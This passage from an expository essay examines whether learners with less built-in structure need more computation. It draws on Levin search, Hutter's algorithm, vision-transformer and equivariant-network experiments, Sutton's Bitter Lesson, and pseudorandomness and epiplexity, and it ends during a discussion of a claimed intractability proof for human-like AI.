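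Each correct bit halves the search time, so 30 correct bits shorten the search by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion, from 37 million years to 12 days. Each misleading bit doubles the search time because it halves the right program's share, so ten of them lengthen the 12 days to 35 years. If an assumption gives the right program no share at all, the search never ends.

A learner can limit the harm from a false assumption, though, by spending half its time searching as if the assumption were true and half searching without it. If the assumption is worth 30 bits, the learner still gains 29 when it is true, and when it is false the search takes only twice as long as it would have without the assumption. Schmidhuber points out in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that programmers who can't decide between two search methods can likewise run both in parallel, which slows the search by a factor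 of at most two.

A learner can guard against a wrong assumption by trying several, but the computation it needs rises with the number it tries. A learner that divides its time equally among 1,000 assumptions, one of which is true, takes 1,000 times as long as a learner that starts with the true one. The data needed to choose among them grow only logarithmically with their number, so trying more assumptions tends to increase the computation needed more than the data.

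The arithmetic fits the scale view well, but it applies only to blind search. A learner with a method that exploits the problem's structure, such as elimination for parity rules, doesn't have to try candidates one by one. Although Hutter thinks intelligence can be defined in a few formulas, he agrees that in practice designers should supply special-purpose algorithms from the start to reduce computation.

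### The same trade-off in data

A learner that assumes less about a numerical function mainly needs more data to estimate it. Suppose the function takes d inputs between 0 and 1, and the learner sees its value, plus random noise, at n random points. The smoothness s is roughly how many times the function can be differentiated before it becomes too jagged. For the hardest functions of a given smoothness, the best achievable squared error falls as n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

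When s = 1, for example, the function changes by at most about 0.1 over a distance of 0.1. The learner can divide the input space into cells 0.1 wide and predict the average of the examples in each cell. Variation within a cell contributes a squared error of about 0.01. If the noise has variance 1, the learner needs 100 examples per cell to reduce the error from noise to 0.01 as well. The total is 10⁴ examples for the 10² cells that two inputs give, and 10²² examples for the 10²⁰ cells that twenty inputs give. Even at a million examples per second, collecting 10²² would take over 300 million years.

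This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality. *Minimax-optimal rates for sparse additive models over kernel classes via convex programming* (2010) describes it as affecting most natural classes of functions. Further regularities greatly reduce the cost, as these figures for a squared error of 0.01 show. The figures are accurate only up to constant factors, which can be large.

| What holds of the function of 20 inputs | Examples needed |
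| --- | --- |
| Smoothness 1 | 10²² |
| Smoothness 2 | 10¹² |
| Smoothness 10 | 10⁴ |
| Smoothness 1, and it is a sum of ten functions of two inputs each | 10⁶ |
| Smoothness 1, and only two inputs matter | 10⁴ |

In the last row, the learner doesn't need to know in advance which two inputs matter. There are only 190 pairs, so the learner can fit a function to each and compare the results on held-back data. This takes few extra examples and closes nearly all of the gap between 10²² and 10⁴. *Rodeo* (2008) presents a greedy method that selects inputs while it fits the function. Under certain assumptions, the method learns almost as fast "as if these variables were isolated in advance". *Minimax-optimal nonparametric regression in high dimensions* (2014) derives rates for functions in which only a few inputs matter, and for sums like the one in the fourth row, where many inputs matter but each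 term uses only a few.

However, *Selection of variables and dimension reduction in high-dimensional non-parametric regression* (2008) warns that finding the relevant inputs can be hard. Trying 190 pairs is trivial, but if ten inputs out of 1,000 matter, as in the box with 1,000 switches, a learner that has to try every group faces about 2^78 of them, so in Levin's terms it is missing 78 bits. Greedy methods avoid this search when each relevant input has a detectable effect on its own, which isn't true of the inputs of a parity rule. The discovered structure therefore saves a huge amount of data, but finding it may take a lot of computation.

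### Broad predictors have to be complex

Solomonoff induction has a short definition and can learn to predict every computable sequence. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg asked whether a computable predictor could also be simple and learn nearly as wide a range of sequences. He counted a sequence as learned if the predictor makes only finitely many mistakes, however much time and data it uses.

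For any predictor, we can construct a sequence that it gets wrong at every step by running the predictor and writing down the opposite of each prediction. A program that generates this sequence needs only the predictor's code and a short instruction to flip the output, so the sequence is about as simple as the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to n bits must therefore be about n bits long itself. If it were much shorter, the sequence it always gets wrong would be one of those it is supposed to learn.

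A predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and copies one that agrees with the data so far. To determine when to stop waiting for the others, it has to contain the exact number of programs that never stop printing, which takes about n bits to store. No general procedure can calculate that number, so the designer would have to get it from somewhere else.

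A length of 1,000 bits isn't very demanding, since it is only 125 bytes. But the predictor in the proof may have to run 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs. Legg notes that the theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include computing time, because flipping one symbol takes almost no computing time. So a predictor that can learn everything computable within some budget needs at least about that budget itself. This lower limit rises in proportion to the budget, not exponentially.

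Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a predictor that gives little weight to sequences that take long to compute. It can predict data from any source whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time. They prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute its predictions, but that an algorithm taking doubly exponential time (roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ) can. The time required could fall anywhere between these bounds.

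Legg's argument also depends on a sequence designed to defeat one particular predictor. A learner might do well in every environment it is likely to meet and still fail on that sequence. The theorem therefore limits breadth over all sequences of a given complexity, but implies little about breadth over a more ordinary collection.

### An algorithm within a factor of five

In Levin search, the penalty for generality multiplies the running time on every problem. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes an algorithm that almost removes this multiplication. It starts with a formal specification of the problem, or with any slow program that solves it, and does three things at once:

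- It spends 10 per cent of its time going through all possible proofs, looking for proofs that some program gives the correct answers within some time limit.
- It spends another 10 per cent calculating what those time limits come to for the input at hand.
- It spends the remaining 80 per cent running whichever program has the lowest limit so far.

Hutter's algorithm takes at most five times the proven time limit of any program proven to solve the same problem, plus a multiple of the time needed to calculate that limit, plus a constant. For example, the schoolbook method multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about 2n³ steps, and a faster method takes a number of steps proportional to n^2.81. If Hutter's algorithm starts with only the schoolbook method, it will take at most about five times as long as the faster method on large enough matrices, because it will find that method and the proof that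 it works.

This refutes the strongest version of the claimed relation, that a general solver must remain exponentially slower than a specialist however large the problem is. But the added constant still grows exponentially with the length of the proof, at about 40·2^(m+1)·m² steps for a proof of m bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, the constant is around 10³⁰⁹. Schmidhuber remarks that constants above 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰, make no sense within this universe. Trevisan shows that this constant, too, can't be polynomial in the length of the program and its proof unless P = NP.

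The algorithm also needs a complete specification of the problem. Hutter says the theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems, and a learner that has to work out the rules of its environment from observations faces such a problem. So for problems of any practical size, the result barely changes how fast the cost of computation rises when a learner assumes less.

### Paying for the search once

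Reuse is a more serious challenge, because it spreads the search over many problems. If a learner finds an l-bit program that runs in t steps and then uses it on N problems of the same size, the average number of steps per problem, including the search, is about t·(1 + 2ˡ/N). When N reaches 2ˡ, the search only doubles this average, and its effect shrinks as N grows further. Reaching that point takes about a billion uses for a 30-bit program and a billion billion for a 60-bit program.

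A learner can save much more if one solution helps it find the next. Schmidhuber built a version of Levin search that stores its earlier solutions, so that new programs can copy them or make their instructions more probable. The main test was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of discs one at a time from one peg to another, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, but a short program that calls itself can generate them all.

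At first the system couldn't solve the puzzle with more than three discs, even after a week. Schmidhuber then trained it on an easier task, printing n 1s followed by n 2s. It found a general program for this task in about 0.3 days, and within another two or three days it found one for the puzzle, which solved every case up to 30 discs. The puzzle program has ten instructions, and the first three raise the probability of the instructions in the earlier solution. By Schmidhuber's figures, this raised the chance of generating the right program from 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹. Without this increase of about 2,000 times, or 11 bits, the search would have taken several years.

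Building in the right structure by hand would have helped even more. Schmidhuber calculates that if the language had contained only the seven instructions the solution mainly relies on, the chance would have been 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, a gain of about 24 bits over giving all 73 instructions equal probability. But the language would no longer have been universal.

A learner may have to search far fewer possibilities when a hard problem breaks up into steps. A blind search for a 300-bit program has to cover about 2³⁰⁰ possibilities. If the program consists of ten 30-bit parts, and the learner can check each part before starting the next, the ten searches together cover only about 10¹⁰. The size of the largest step still matters. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the sun, working at the limits of physics, might find in one minute an additional 200-bit program that runs for 10²⁰ steps,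 but that an additional 300 bits would remain out of reach for centuries.

However, someone has to provide the easier tasks, because Schmidhuber's system doesn't invent them. A badly chosen series of tasks can take longer than the final task alone. The tasks also have to be related. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) prove a limit on how much past data can speed up the search for a solution that a program can check. The largest possible speedup is a factor of 2 to the power of the number of bits of information that the data and the solution share. This factor can't exceed 2ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the process that generates both. If that program is 40 bits long, experience can speed up the search by at most a factor of about 10¹².

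Reuse therefore weakens the claimed relation considerably if "computation" means the work a learner does when it meets a new problem. A system with little built-in structure can solve a new problem quickly because it did the searching earlier, as a neural network does in training. Reuse weakens the relation less if "computation" includes that earlier search, but the total can still be far below 2ˡ when problems share parts or come in a helpful order. When environments have nothing in common, the learner has to repeat the full search in each one.

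## Do systems with less built-in structure need more computation in practice?

One can count the alternatives that Levin search rules out. Nobody can do this for a neural network's training, but researchers can train two networks that differ mainly in how much structure their designs assume, and compare the data and computation each needs. They usually measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

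### Images

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in a picture. This builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. A vision transformer has much less built in. It cuts the picture into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and lets every patch exchange information with every other, so it has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

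Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, trained transformers and convolutional networks on three collections of labelled pictures and then tested them on smaller tasks. The transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of comparable size when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures. They did about as well when trained on 14 million pictures, and better when trained on 303 million. The best transformer trained on the largest collection classified 88.55 per cent of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, compared with 87.54 per cent for a large convolutional network trained on the same collection.

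The three collections differ in more than size, so a second series of runs used random subsets of the largest one. A small transformer did much worse than a convolutional network of about the same speed when both were trained on 9 million pictures, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more.

So the transformers, which assumed less, needed more data. But when both kinds of network could use all 303 million pictures, the transformers reached the same accuracy with a quarter to a half of the computation. Taken alone, this result counts against the scale view's second claim.

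Later work removed most of that advantage. According to *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), the convolutional networks in the original comparison reach similar accuracy when trained with modern methods. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presents an updated convolutional design that performs at least as well as transformers of similar size, even after training on a large dataset. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained convolutional networks on a still larger dataset, with budgets from 400 to 110,000 processor-core hours. The networks matched the published results of transformers with comparable budgets, and the best reached 90.4 per cent on ImageNet. *CoAtNet* (2021) describes a hybrid of the two designs that equalled a very large vision transformer with less than a quarter of the computation. The transformers' advantage in 2020 therefore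 probably came more from training methods and design details than from having fewer built-in assumptions.

When a lot of computation is available, building in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together makes little difference to how much computation a network needs. One reason is that the transformer learns this during training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave each image patch a label that the network could adjust as it trained. Nearby patches ended up with similar labels, and the labels showed a pattern of rows and columns. Labels designed by hand to encode the two-dimensional layout brought no further improvement.

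Using patches is itself an assumption, because it groups neighbouring pixels in advance. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) reports that transformers give better results when they treat every pixel separately. This takes much more computation, because a picture 224 pixels wide and high has 196 patches but 50,176 pixels, so the number of pairs that exchange information rises by a factor of about 65,000.

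### Exact symmetries at matched budgets

Some regularities in physics have no exceptions, unlike the tendency of neighbouring pixels to belong together. A molecule in empty space has the same energy whichever way it faces, and if it turns, the forces on its atoms turn with it. A plain network has to learn this, while an equivariant network guarantees it by design, since rotating its input always rotates its output in the same way.

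In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared a plain transformer with an equivariant one of similar design. Each network took the positions of three to ten rigid objects at two moments and predicted their positions at a third, after they had fallen or collided. Training budgets ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and at each budget the researchers tried several combinations of network size and training length.

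The equivariant network's error was about half the plain network's at every compute budget. The fitted error falls as the budget to the power −0.268 for the plain network and −0.236 for the equivariant one. The plain network would need about 21 times as much computation to match the equivariant one at the bottom of the budget range, and about 9 times as much at the top. The fitted curves would meet near 10²⁷ FLOPs if extended far beyond the data, but the uncertainties of the two exponents overlap, so the curves may never meet.

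FLOPs are also an imperfect measure of training time. In these experiments, two networks with the same FLOP count could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten, partly because the equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently. A 9- to 21-fold reduction in FLOPs could therefore largely disappear when measured in training time.

Brehmer and colleagues then fixed the computation at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and varied the amount of data. The equivariant network's lead widened as the data became scarcer. The plain network closed this gap when it trained on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the examples (data augmentation) and went through the data thousands of times. The researchers supplied the same knowledge of the symmetry through these copies, so the result doesn't show that a network can find the symmetry unaided from little data.

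Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a lead that grows with computation. They trained four kinds of network on 34 million molecules to predict energies and forces. The exponents in the table describe how fast the error falls as computation increases. The last column, calculated from them, gives the factor by which computation must grow to halve the error.

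| Network | How it handles rotation | Exponent | Computation to halve the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | has to learn it | 0.142 | × 132 |
| EGNN | exactly, using simple arrows in space | 0.173 | × 55 |
| GemNet-OC | exactly, using distances and angles | 0.255 | × 15 |
| eSEN | exactly, using more detailed geometric quantities | 0.403 | × 5.6 |

Neither data augmentation nor a penalty for breaking the symmetry improved the plain network's exponent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should not leave fundamental symmetries for the network to learn, especially at large scale.

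However, the last three networks all respect rotational symmetry exactly, and their exponents still range from 0.173 to 0.403, so most of the spread must come from how richly each network describes an arrangement of atoms. The difference between the first two rows is the best estimate of what the symmetry itself contributes, though those two networks also differ in other ways. The experiments were also fairly small, because every network had to fit on a single graphics processor.

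Two other studies compared plain networks with eSEN, the strongest network in the table, and neither found eSEN far ahead. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary transformer with a billion adjustable parameters, no built-in rotational symmetry and no list of which atoms were close together. They compared it with a six-million-parameter eSEN network that had the same training data and the same number of FLOPs. The transformer's accuracy was competitive, and it took less time to train and run because current hardware and software suit transformers.

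The transformer had also learned much of the structure that specialists build into their networks. Kreiman and colleagues rotated molecules and compared the forces it predicted with the correctly rotated ones. The average similarity was above 0.99, where 1 means identical directions. In the early layers, the influence of one atom on another dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), about where designers of specialised networks set a cutoff by hand.

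Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, report a similar result for a network that has to learn rotational symmetry but has some other symmetries built in. It trained for three times as many passes over a collection of small molecules as eSEN did, but each pass took less computation, and they estimate that the total was about the same. The network had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven groups of test molecules and lower force errors on five.

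These studies don't isolate the effect of symmetry well, because the networks also differ in size and design. In their review *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026) note that the gains from equivariance often vanish once researchers allow for the extra parameters it brings. They leave open whether built-in physics still helps at extreme scale. Brehmer and colleagues' comparison is the cleanest of the four, because their two transformers are so alike, and they found a roughly constant advantage. But they tested only one task, and their largest runs used about a millionth of the computation used for the largest language models of the time.

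### Sutton's argument

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) that this kind of advantage doesn't last. He concluded from 70 years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and attributed this to the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to work as if their supply of computation were fixed, so they build in what people know about the problem. Within a few years much more computation is available, and a simpler method overtakes theirs.

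One of Sutton's examples is chess. Many researchers had tried to exploit human understanding of the game's special structure, but the system that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search.

This history illustrates the trade-off, because the winning system had fewer built-in assumptions about good play and used more computation. Sutton also accepts that if computation were fixed, human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. The scale view's second claim is about how much computation a learner needs, while Sutton's is about how much will soon be available to it.

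But cheaper computation helps both the general method and the specialised one, so it doesn't by itself explain why the general method overtakes. If the computing budget grows a thousandfold, then by Brehmer and colleagues' curves the plain network's error falls by a factor of 6.4 and the equivariant network's by a factor of 5.1, which leaves the equivariant network ahead over the range they tested. By Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's curves, the plain network's error falls by a factor of 2.7 and eSEN's by a factor of 16, so the plain network falls further behind. For the general method to overtake, something about the built-in structure must limit how much the specialised method improves.

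One possibility is that the built-in structure is partly wrong. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) tested this with small networks that classified points in a ring. The labels formed a petal pattern that repeated up to twelve times around the ring. One network averaged its predictions over copies of each point rotated by the correct angle. Another used a wrong angle and needed more examples than a network with no built-in symmetry. The study was small and exploratory, but the harm from the wrong angle was its most robust result.

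Rules of thumb about chess positions have exceptions, so a system that relies on them will make some mistakes however much it computes. Rotational symmetry has no exceptions in the molecular task, and Creed and colleagues describe a reply to Sutton, known as the "Bittersweet Lesson", that applies this point to physics more generally. According to that reply, designers should keep building in symmetries and conservation laws because they are truths about the world.

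Building a true assumption into a system can still slow it down if the assumption is awkward to compute with. The plain transformer of Kreiman and colleagues was faster than eSEN at the same FLOP count because many people had already optimised hardware and software for transformers. Specialised designs often need their own optimisation, whereas a general design can benefit from work done for other problems.

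Human knowledge can also enter through the choice of data. Creed and colleagues cite a case in which networks trained on 400,000 carefully selected atomic structures matched or outperformed networks trained on a collection 250 times larger. A system with a very general design may therefore still depend on a good deal of expert knowledge.

### Networks trained on random programs

Some researchers try to give a network as little specific structure as possible by training it to imitate Solomonoff induction, the method that predicts with every program at once. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes the procedure:

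1. Generate random programs for a universal computer.
2. Run them and record their output.
3. Train a network to predict each output one symbol at a time.

The network is never given the programs, so to predict well it has to use the first part of a sequence to infer what kind of process is producing it. Most of the search takes place during training, and each later prediction takes only one run of the network. The paper concludes that networks can learn universal prediction strategies from such data.

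Sampling programs at random doesn't avoid the exponential computation that universal search needs, however, because any particular long program rarely turns up. In a language with eight instructions, a given program of ten instructions appears about once in a billion samples, and one of twenty about once in a billion billion. A network may not need to see that exact program, because many programs produce the same output and it may generalise from simpler ones. But a network of fixed size does a limited amount of computation per symbol, so it can't imitate programs that need much more to produce their next output. In practice, such a network can learn a broad range of patterns only if they are fairly short to describe and quick to compute.

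*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) reports that training of this kind can help with real tasks, even when researchers generate the data before they know the task. Purely random symbols are among the least useful training data because they contain nothing to predict, so the method adds structure by passing random data through randomly chosen computations. In the limit of many passes, the data approach Solomonoff's distribution.

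*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) also assumes very little about the task. A generator writes programs in a minimal language whose instructions change symbols on a tape, repeat steps, and read or print symbols. Every string of instructions is a valid program, and the learner trains only on the programs' output. In principle the generator can produce data from any computable process, though a limit on output length restricts this.

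In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) give one measure of the benefit. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program that generates training data, and scored each version by training a network on its output and then on real text or computer code. With the best programs, the network needed 9 to 33 per cent fewer steps of training on the real data to reach the same accuracy as with hand-designed synthetic data.

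This saving is modest, and it doesn't account for the computation used to find the programs, since every candidate required a round of training. Gu and colleagues reduced that computation by continuing to train a single network instead of starting over each time. The language model that wrote the programs had also learned from human text, so the method relies on a lot of structure that other systems had already discovered. Training on synthetic data gave the network a better starting point, but it still had to learn from real examples.

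### Which regularities are expensive to leave out

Whether a network can feasibly learn a regularity depends heavily on the regularity. Bigi and colleagues estimated how many altered copies of each example a plain network would need to learn various symmetries by data augmentation. They assumed that the energy changes appreciably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström. The last column gives their estimates in bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of copies.

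| Symmetry | Copies needed | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mirror-like inversion | 2 | 1 |
| Rotation | about 20,000 | 14 |
| Shifting a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide | about 1,000,000 | 20 |
| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 2.7 × 10³² | 108 |

This matches what designers do. Several recent networks for molecules and materials learn how to handle rotation from data, because large datasets already contain similar groups of atoms in different orientations. But almost all of these networks are designed so that the order in which a file lists the atoms doesn't affect the output.

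An experiment in *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) shows how slowly data can make up for a missing symmetry of this last kind. Two networks received lists of numbers and had to classify each list by whether its median, standard deviation and range all exceeded certain values. The order of the numbers didn't affect the answer, and one network ignored it by design while the other had to learn to ignore it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

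| Numbers in the list | Plain, 1,000 examples | Plain, 100,000 examples | Order built in, 1,000 examples | Order built in, 100,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 85.8 | 96.8 | 97.9 | 99.5 |
| 16 | 75.6 | 91.8 | 97.4 | 99.4 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 81.0 | 97.8 | 99.3 |

In every row, the plain network does worse with 100,000 examples than the other network does with 1,000. Extra data shrinks the gap from about 12 percentage points to under 3 for lists of eight, but only from 27 to 18 for lists of 32.

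Counting copies can exaggerate the difficulty, though. Kreiman and colleagues numbered the atoms in each molecule, so their transformer could have treated the same atoms differently when they were listed in a different order. After training, shuffling the atoms changed its energy predictions by less than 5 per cent of its usual error, even though training can't have covered more than a tiny fraction of the possible orders. The transformer only had to learn to ignore the numbers, because it applies the same operations to every atom, which already builds in the rest of the symmetry.

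The experimental evidence that built-in structure helps is clearest when the data are fixed and limited. A network with the correct structure then needs fewer examples, often by a large factor. The evidence is weaker when the amount of computation is fixed. Brehmer and colleagues' network needed roughly ten to twenty times fewer FLOPs with built-in rotational symmetry, but convolutional networks and vision transformers performed about equally well. In Adly's experiment, the correct symmetry reduced the number of examples needed but not the total computation, because the network had to process several rotated copies of each example.

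For very large budgets, the molecular studies differ on whether the advantage grows, stays the same or disappears. These results do not establish a general law relating the amount of built-in structure to the computation needed. The claim fits them best if it is limited to some regularities. Leaving a regularity out of a network's design adds little computation if the network can learn it from a manageable number of ordinary examples, as it can for neighbouring pixels and for rotation. The computation needed becomes prohibitive when the number of cases grows very rapidly and nothing else in the design helps the network generalise from the few in its training data.

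## Can an environment have structure that no affordable learner can use?

Given enough examples, the networks in those experiments could learn many of the missing regularities. Cryptography relies on regularities that are much harder to learn. A short, fast program produces the data, but a learner that sees only the data can't find the pattern in any feasible amount of time.

### A lamp controlled by a cipher

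Suppose the box with 20 switches numbers its settings from 0 to 1,048,575. To set the lamp, it encrypts the current setting's number with a secret 128-bit key and uses the first bit of the result. A program of a few thousand bits, including the key, can do this, so the full list of readings has a very low Kolmogorov complexity for its length.

A learner that knows the cipher but not the key needs little data to identify the key. Each wrong key has an even chance of agreeing with any given reading, so after 135 tests the chance that any wrong key survives is below 1 per cent. But there are 2¹²⁸ keys, and a machine testing 10¹⁸ per second would take about 11 trillion years to try them all. For a good cipher, nobody knows a much faster method, and the readings look like coin tosses to a learner with realistic computing power.

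A pseudorandom generator is a function that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. This means that any such algorithm's probability of answering "random" differs between the two kinds of string by at most a negligible amount, one that shrinks faster than 1/kᶜ for every fixed c, where k is the length of the seed. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this is equivalent to requiring that no polynomial-time algorithm can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. The numerical library Jax generates random numbers much as the box does, by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key.

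If one-way functions exist, as most of modern cryptography assumes, an environment can have structure that no polynomial-time learner can use. A computer can evaluate a one-way function in polynomial time but can't reverse it in polynomial time, except with negligible probability. Pseudorandom generators require one-way functions, and nobody has proved that either exists. A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P ≠ NP.

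### Separating structure from noise under a time limit

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't capture this, even in versions that limit the program's running time, because the generator is itself a short and fast program. Running it is easy. The hard part is working out which seed produced the data. Finzi and colleagues therefore define two quantities that depend on how much time the observer has:

1. Choose a time limit T.
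2. Consider every program that, within T steps, can calculate the probability it assigns to any possible set of data and can also generate data with those probabilities.
3. For each program, add its length in bits to the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its probabilities. An outcome of probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits.
4. Take the program with the smallest total. Its length is the structural information S_T, which they call epiplexity. The average number of bits for encoding the data is the time-bounded entropy H_T, which measures how random the data look.

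The table applies the definitions to the full list of lamp readings, assuming a randomly chosen parity subset or key. The program lengths are approximate.

| What controls the lamp | Time limit | Structure S_T (bits) | Randomness H_T (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity of an unknown subset | affordable | a few hundred | 20 |
| Coin tosses | any | very few | 1,048,576 |
| Cipher with an unknown key | none | a few thousand | 128 |
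| Cipher with an unknown key | affordable | very few | about 1,048,576 |

With unlimited time, a program can try every key, so only the 128 bits of the key are unpredictable. Within a practical time limit, no program can tell the cipher box from the coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove this for pseudorandom generators in general. For a polynomial-time observer, an n-bit output has almost n bits of randomness and barely more than a constant amount of structure.

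The definition limits how long the program may run, but not how long it may take to find that program. If the key were fixed in advance, the best program would contain the key, and the readings would count as fully predictable even though no learner could find that program with a feasible amount of computation. Averaging over all keys prevents this.

The theory guarantees only a little structure. If one-way functions exist, some data sources have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, so doubling the data raises the guaranteed amount by only a constant number of bits. The evidence that real data contain far more structure comes from training neural networks.

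### Estimating structure from training

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. A network's loss is the number of bits it needs to encode the next token, a small unit of data such as part of a word. The simplest estimate of S_T is the area between the loss curve and its final level. For example, if the loss falls steadily from 5 bits to 3 bits per token over a million tokens, the estimate is a million bits of structure, and the remaining 3 bits per token count as randomness. On random data the loss never falls, and on very simple data it falls at once, so both give a small area.

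For each budget, which has to cover both training and use, they look for the network size and training length that minimize the total of structure and randomness. A more rigorous method, in which a second network learns from samples that the first one generates, is two to ten times slower. The area method usually gives figures several times larger, though the two methods tend to rank datasets in the same order.

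One experiment used cellular automata, which are rows of cells containing 0 or 1. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The networks saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict its state after 48 steps. Each dataset had 100 million tokens.

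Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the pattern has only moved along the row. The network learned this quickly, and both S_T and H_T were low. It made no progress on rule 30, which therefore had maximal randomness and no measurable structure. On rule 54, the loss fell slowly and kept falling with more computation, which indicates a lot of structure along with some randomness. Yet the three rules are the same length and take the same number of steps to run.

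Some learners with limited compute could still identify Rule 30. Applying it 48 times to 64 cells takes 3,072 look-ups, so a learner could try all 256 rules on one example with fewer than 800,000. The data look random to a network that has to give the final state directly, so the result depends on the kind of learner as well as its compute budget.

In a related test, the researchers hid some of the 32 starting cells and ran rule 30 for only four steps. The computation needed to reach the best possible loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. Trying every combination of hidden values would produce the same growth. The researchers infer from this growth, rather than from inspecting the network, that it uses this strategy.

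### Does more structure help with new tasks?

Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same chess games in two formats. In one, the moves came first and the final position last, so the network could work out the position from the moves. In the other, the position came first, and the network had to predict the moves that led to it. The second format had higher estimates of both randomness and structure when there was enough computation, but the difference disappeared when there was little.

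Finzi and colleagues then trained the networks further on two new tasks. The networks did equally well at finding the best move in chess puzzles, but the one trained on the harder format was significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. This fits the idea that the harder format makes a network learn more about positions. But this is one comparison on two tasks, and they stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task, because the structure a network has learned may be irrelevant to it.

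They also compared kinds of data at a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, using networks with up to 160 million parameters. Internet text had the most structure, followed by chess games and then small pictures. More than 99 per cent of the information in the pictures was random, since much of it concerned exact pixel values. The greater structure in text may help explain why training on it transfers so widely, although a comparison of only three kinds of data isn't enough to establish this.

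### Learning more than the rule contains

A learner with little computing power may also find more structure in data than there is in the process that produced it. Finzi and colleagues' main example is John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are.

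These two sentences are enough to predict any future state if the observer has enough computing power to apply them repeatedly. An observer without that much computing power must learn what tends to appear on the grid: blocks that stay still, shapes that blink, and gliders, which move one cell diagonally every four steps. To find a lone glider after a million steps, the first observer updates the grid a million times, while the second divides a million by four and moves the glider 250,000 cells diagonally. The second observer also has to know how gliders behave in collisions, so it needs a much longer program.

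Finzi and colleagues expect the number of patterns worth knowing to grow without limit as the board gets larger. They haven't proved this for the Game of Life, but they found similar behaviour with rule 54. They compared a network that predicted the final row directly with one that worked through the intermediate rows. Below a certain amount of compute, direct prediction gave better results, and the estimated structure at first rose with computation. Above that amount, the step-by-step network suddenly did better and the estimate dropped sharply, probably because the network had learned the short rule and now had enough compute to apply it. They consider this case unusual and expect more computation to reveal more structure in most natural data.

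The Game of Life illustrates the scale view's second claim. An observer that exploits only the update rule needs the most computation, and one that also exploits gliders needs less. But the facts about gliders all follow from the rule, so the game itself has no single number of regularities. How many a learner should exploit depends on how much computation it can do.

### Is human-like AI too expensive to learn?

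Human behaviour might have structure that no learner can use with a feasible amount of computation. In 2024, Iris van Rooij and five co-authors claimed to have proved that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, a result they called the Ingenia theorem. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the proof does not support the claim.

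The learner receives samples, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. It must find a program of at most K bits that chooses a suitable behaviour more often than random choice would. The learner's probability of success and the program's margin over random choice only have to be non-negligible, which means at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d, where n is the size of the situation in bits. This is an easy target, so a proof that no learner can reach it would be impressive. For example, if a situation takes 1,000 bits to describe and five out of 100 possible behaviours are suitable, random choice is right 5 per cent of the time. With d = 2, a program that was right 5.0001 per cent of the time would pass.

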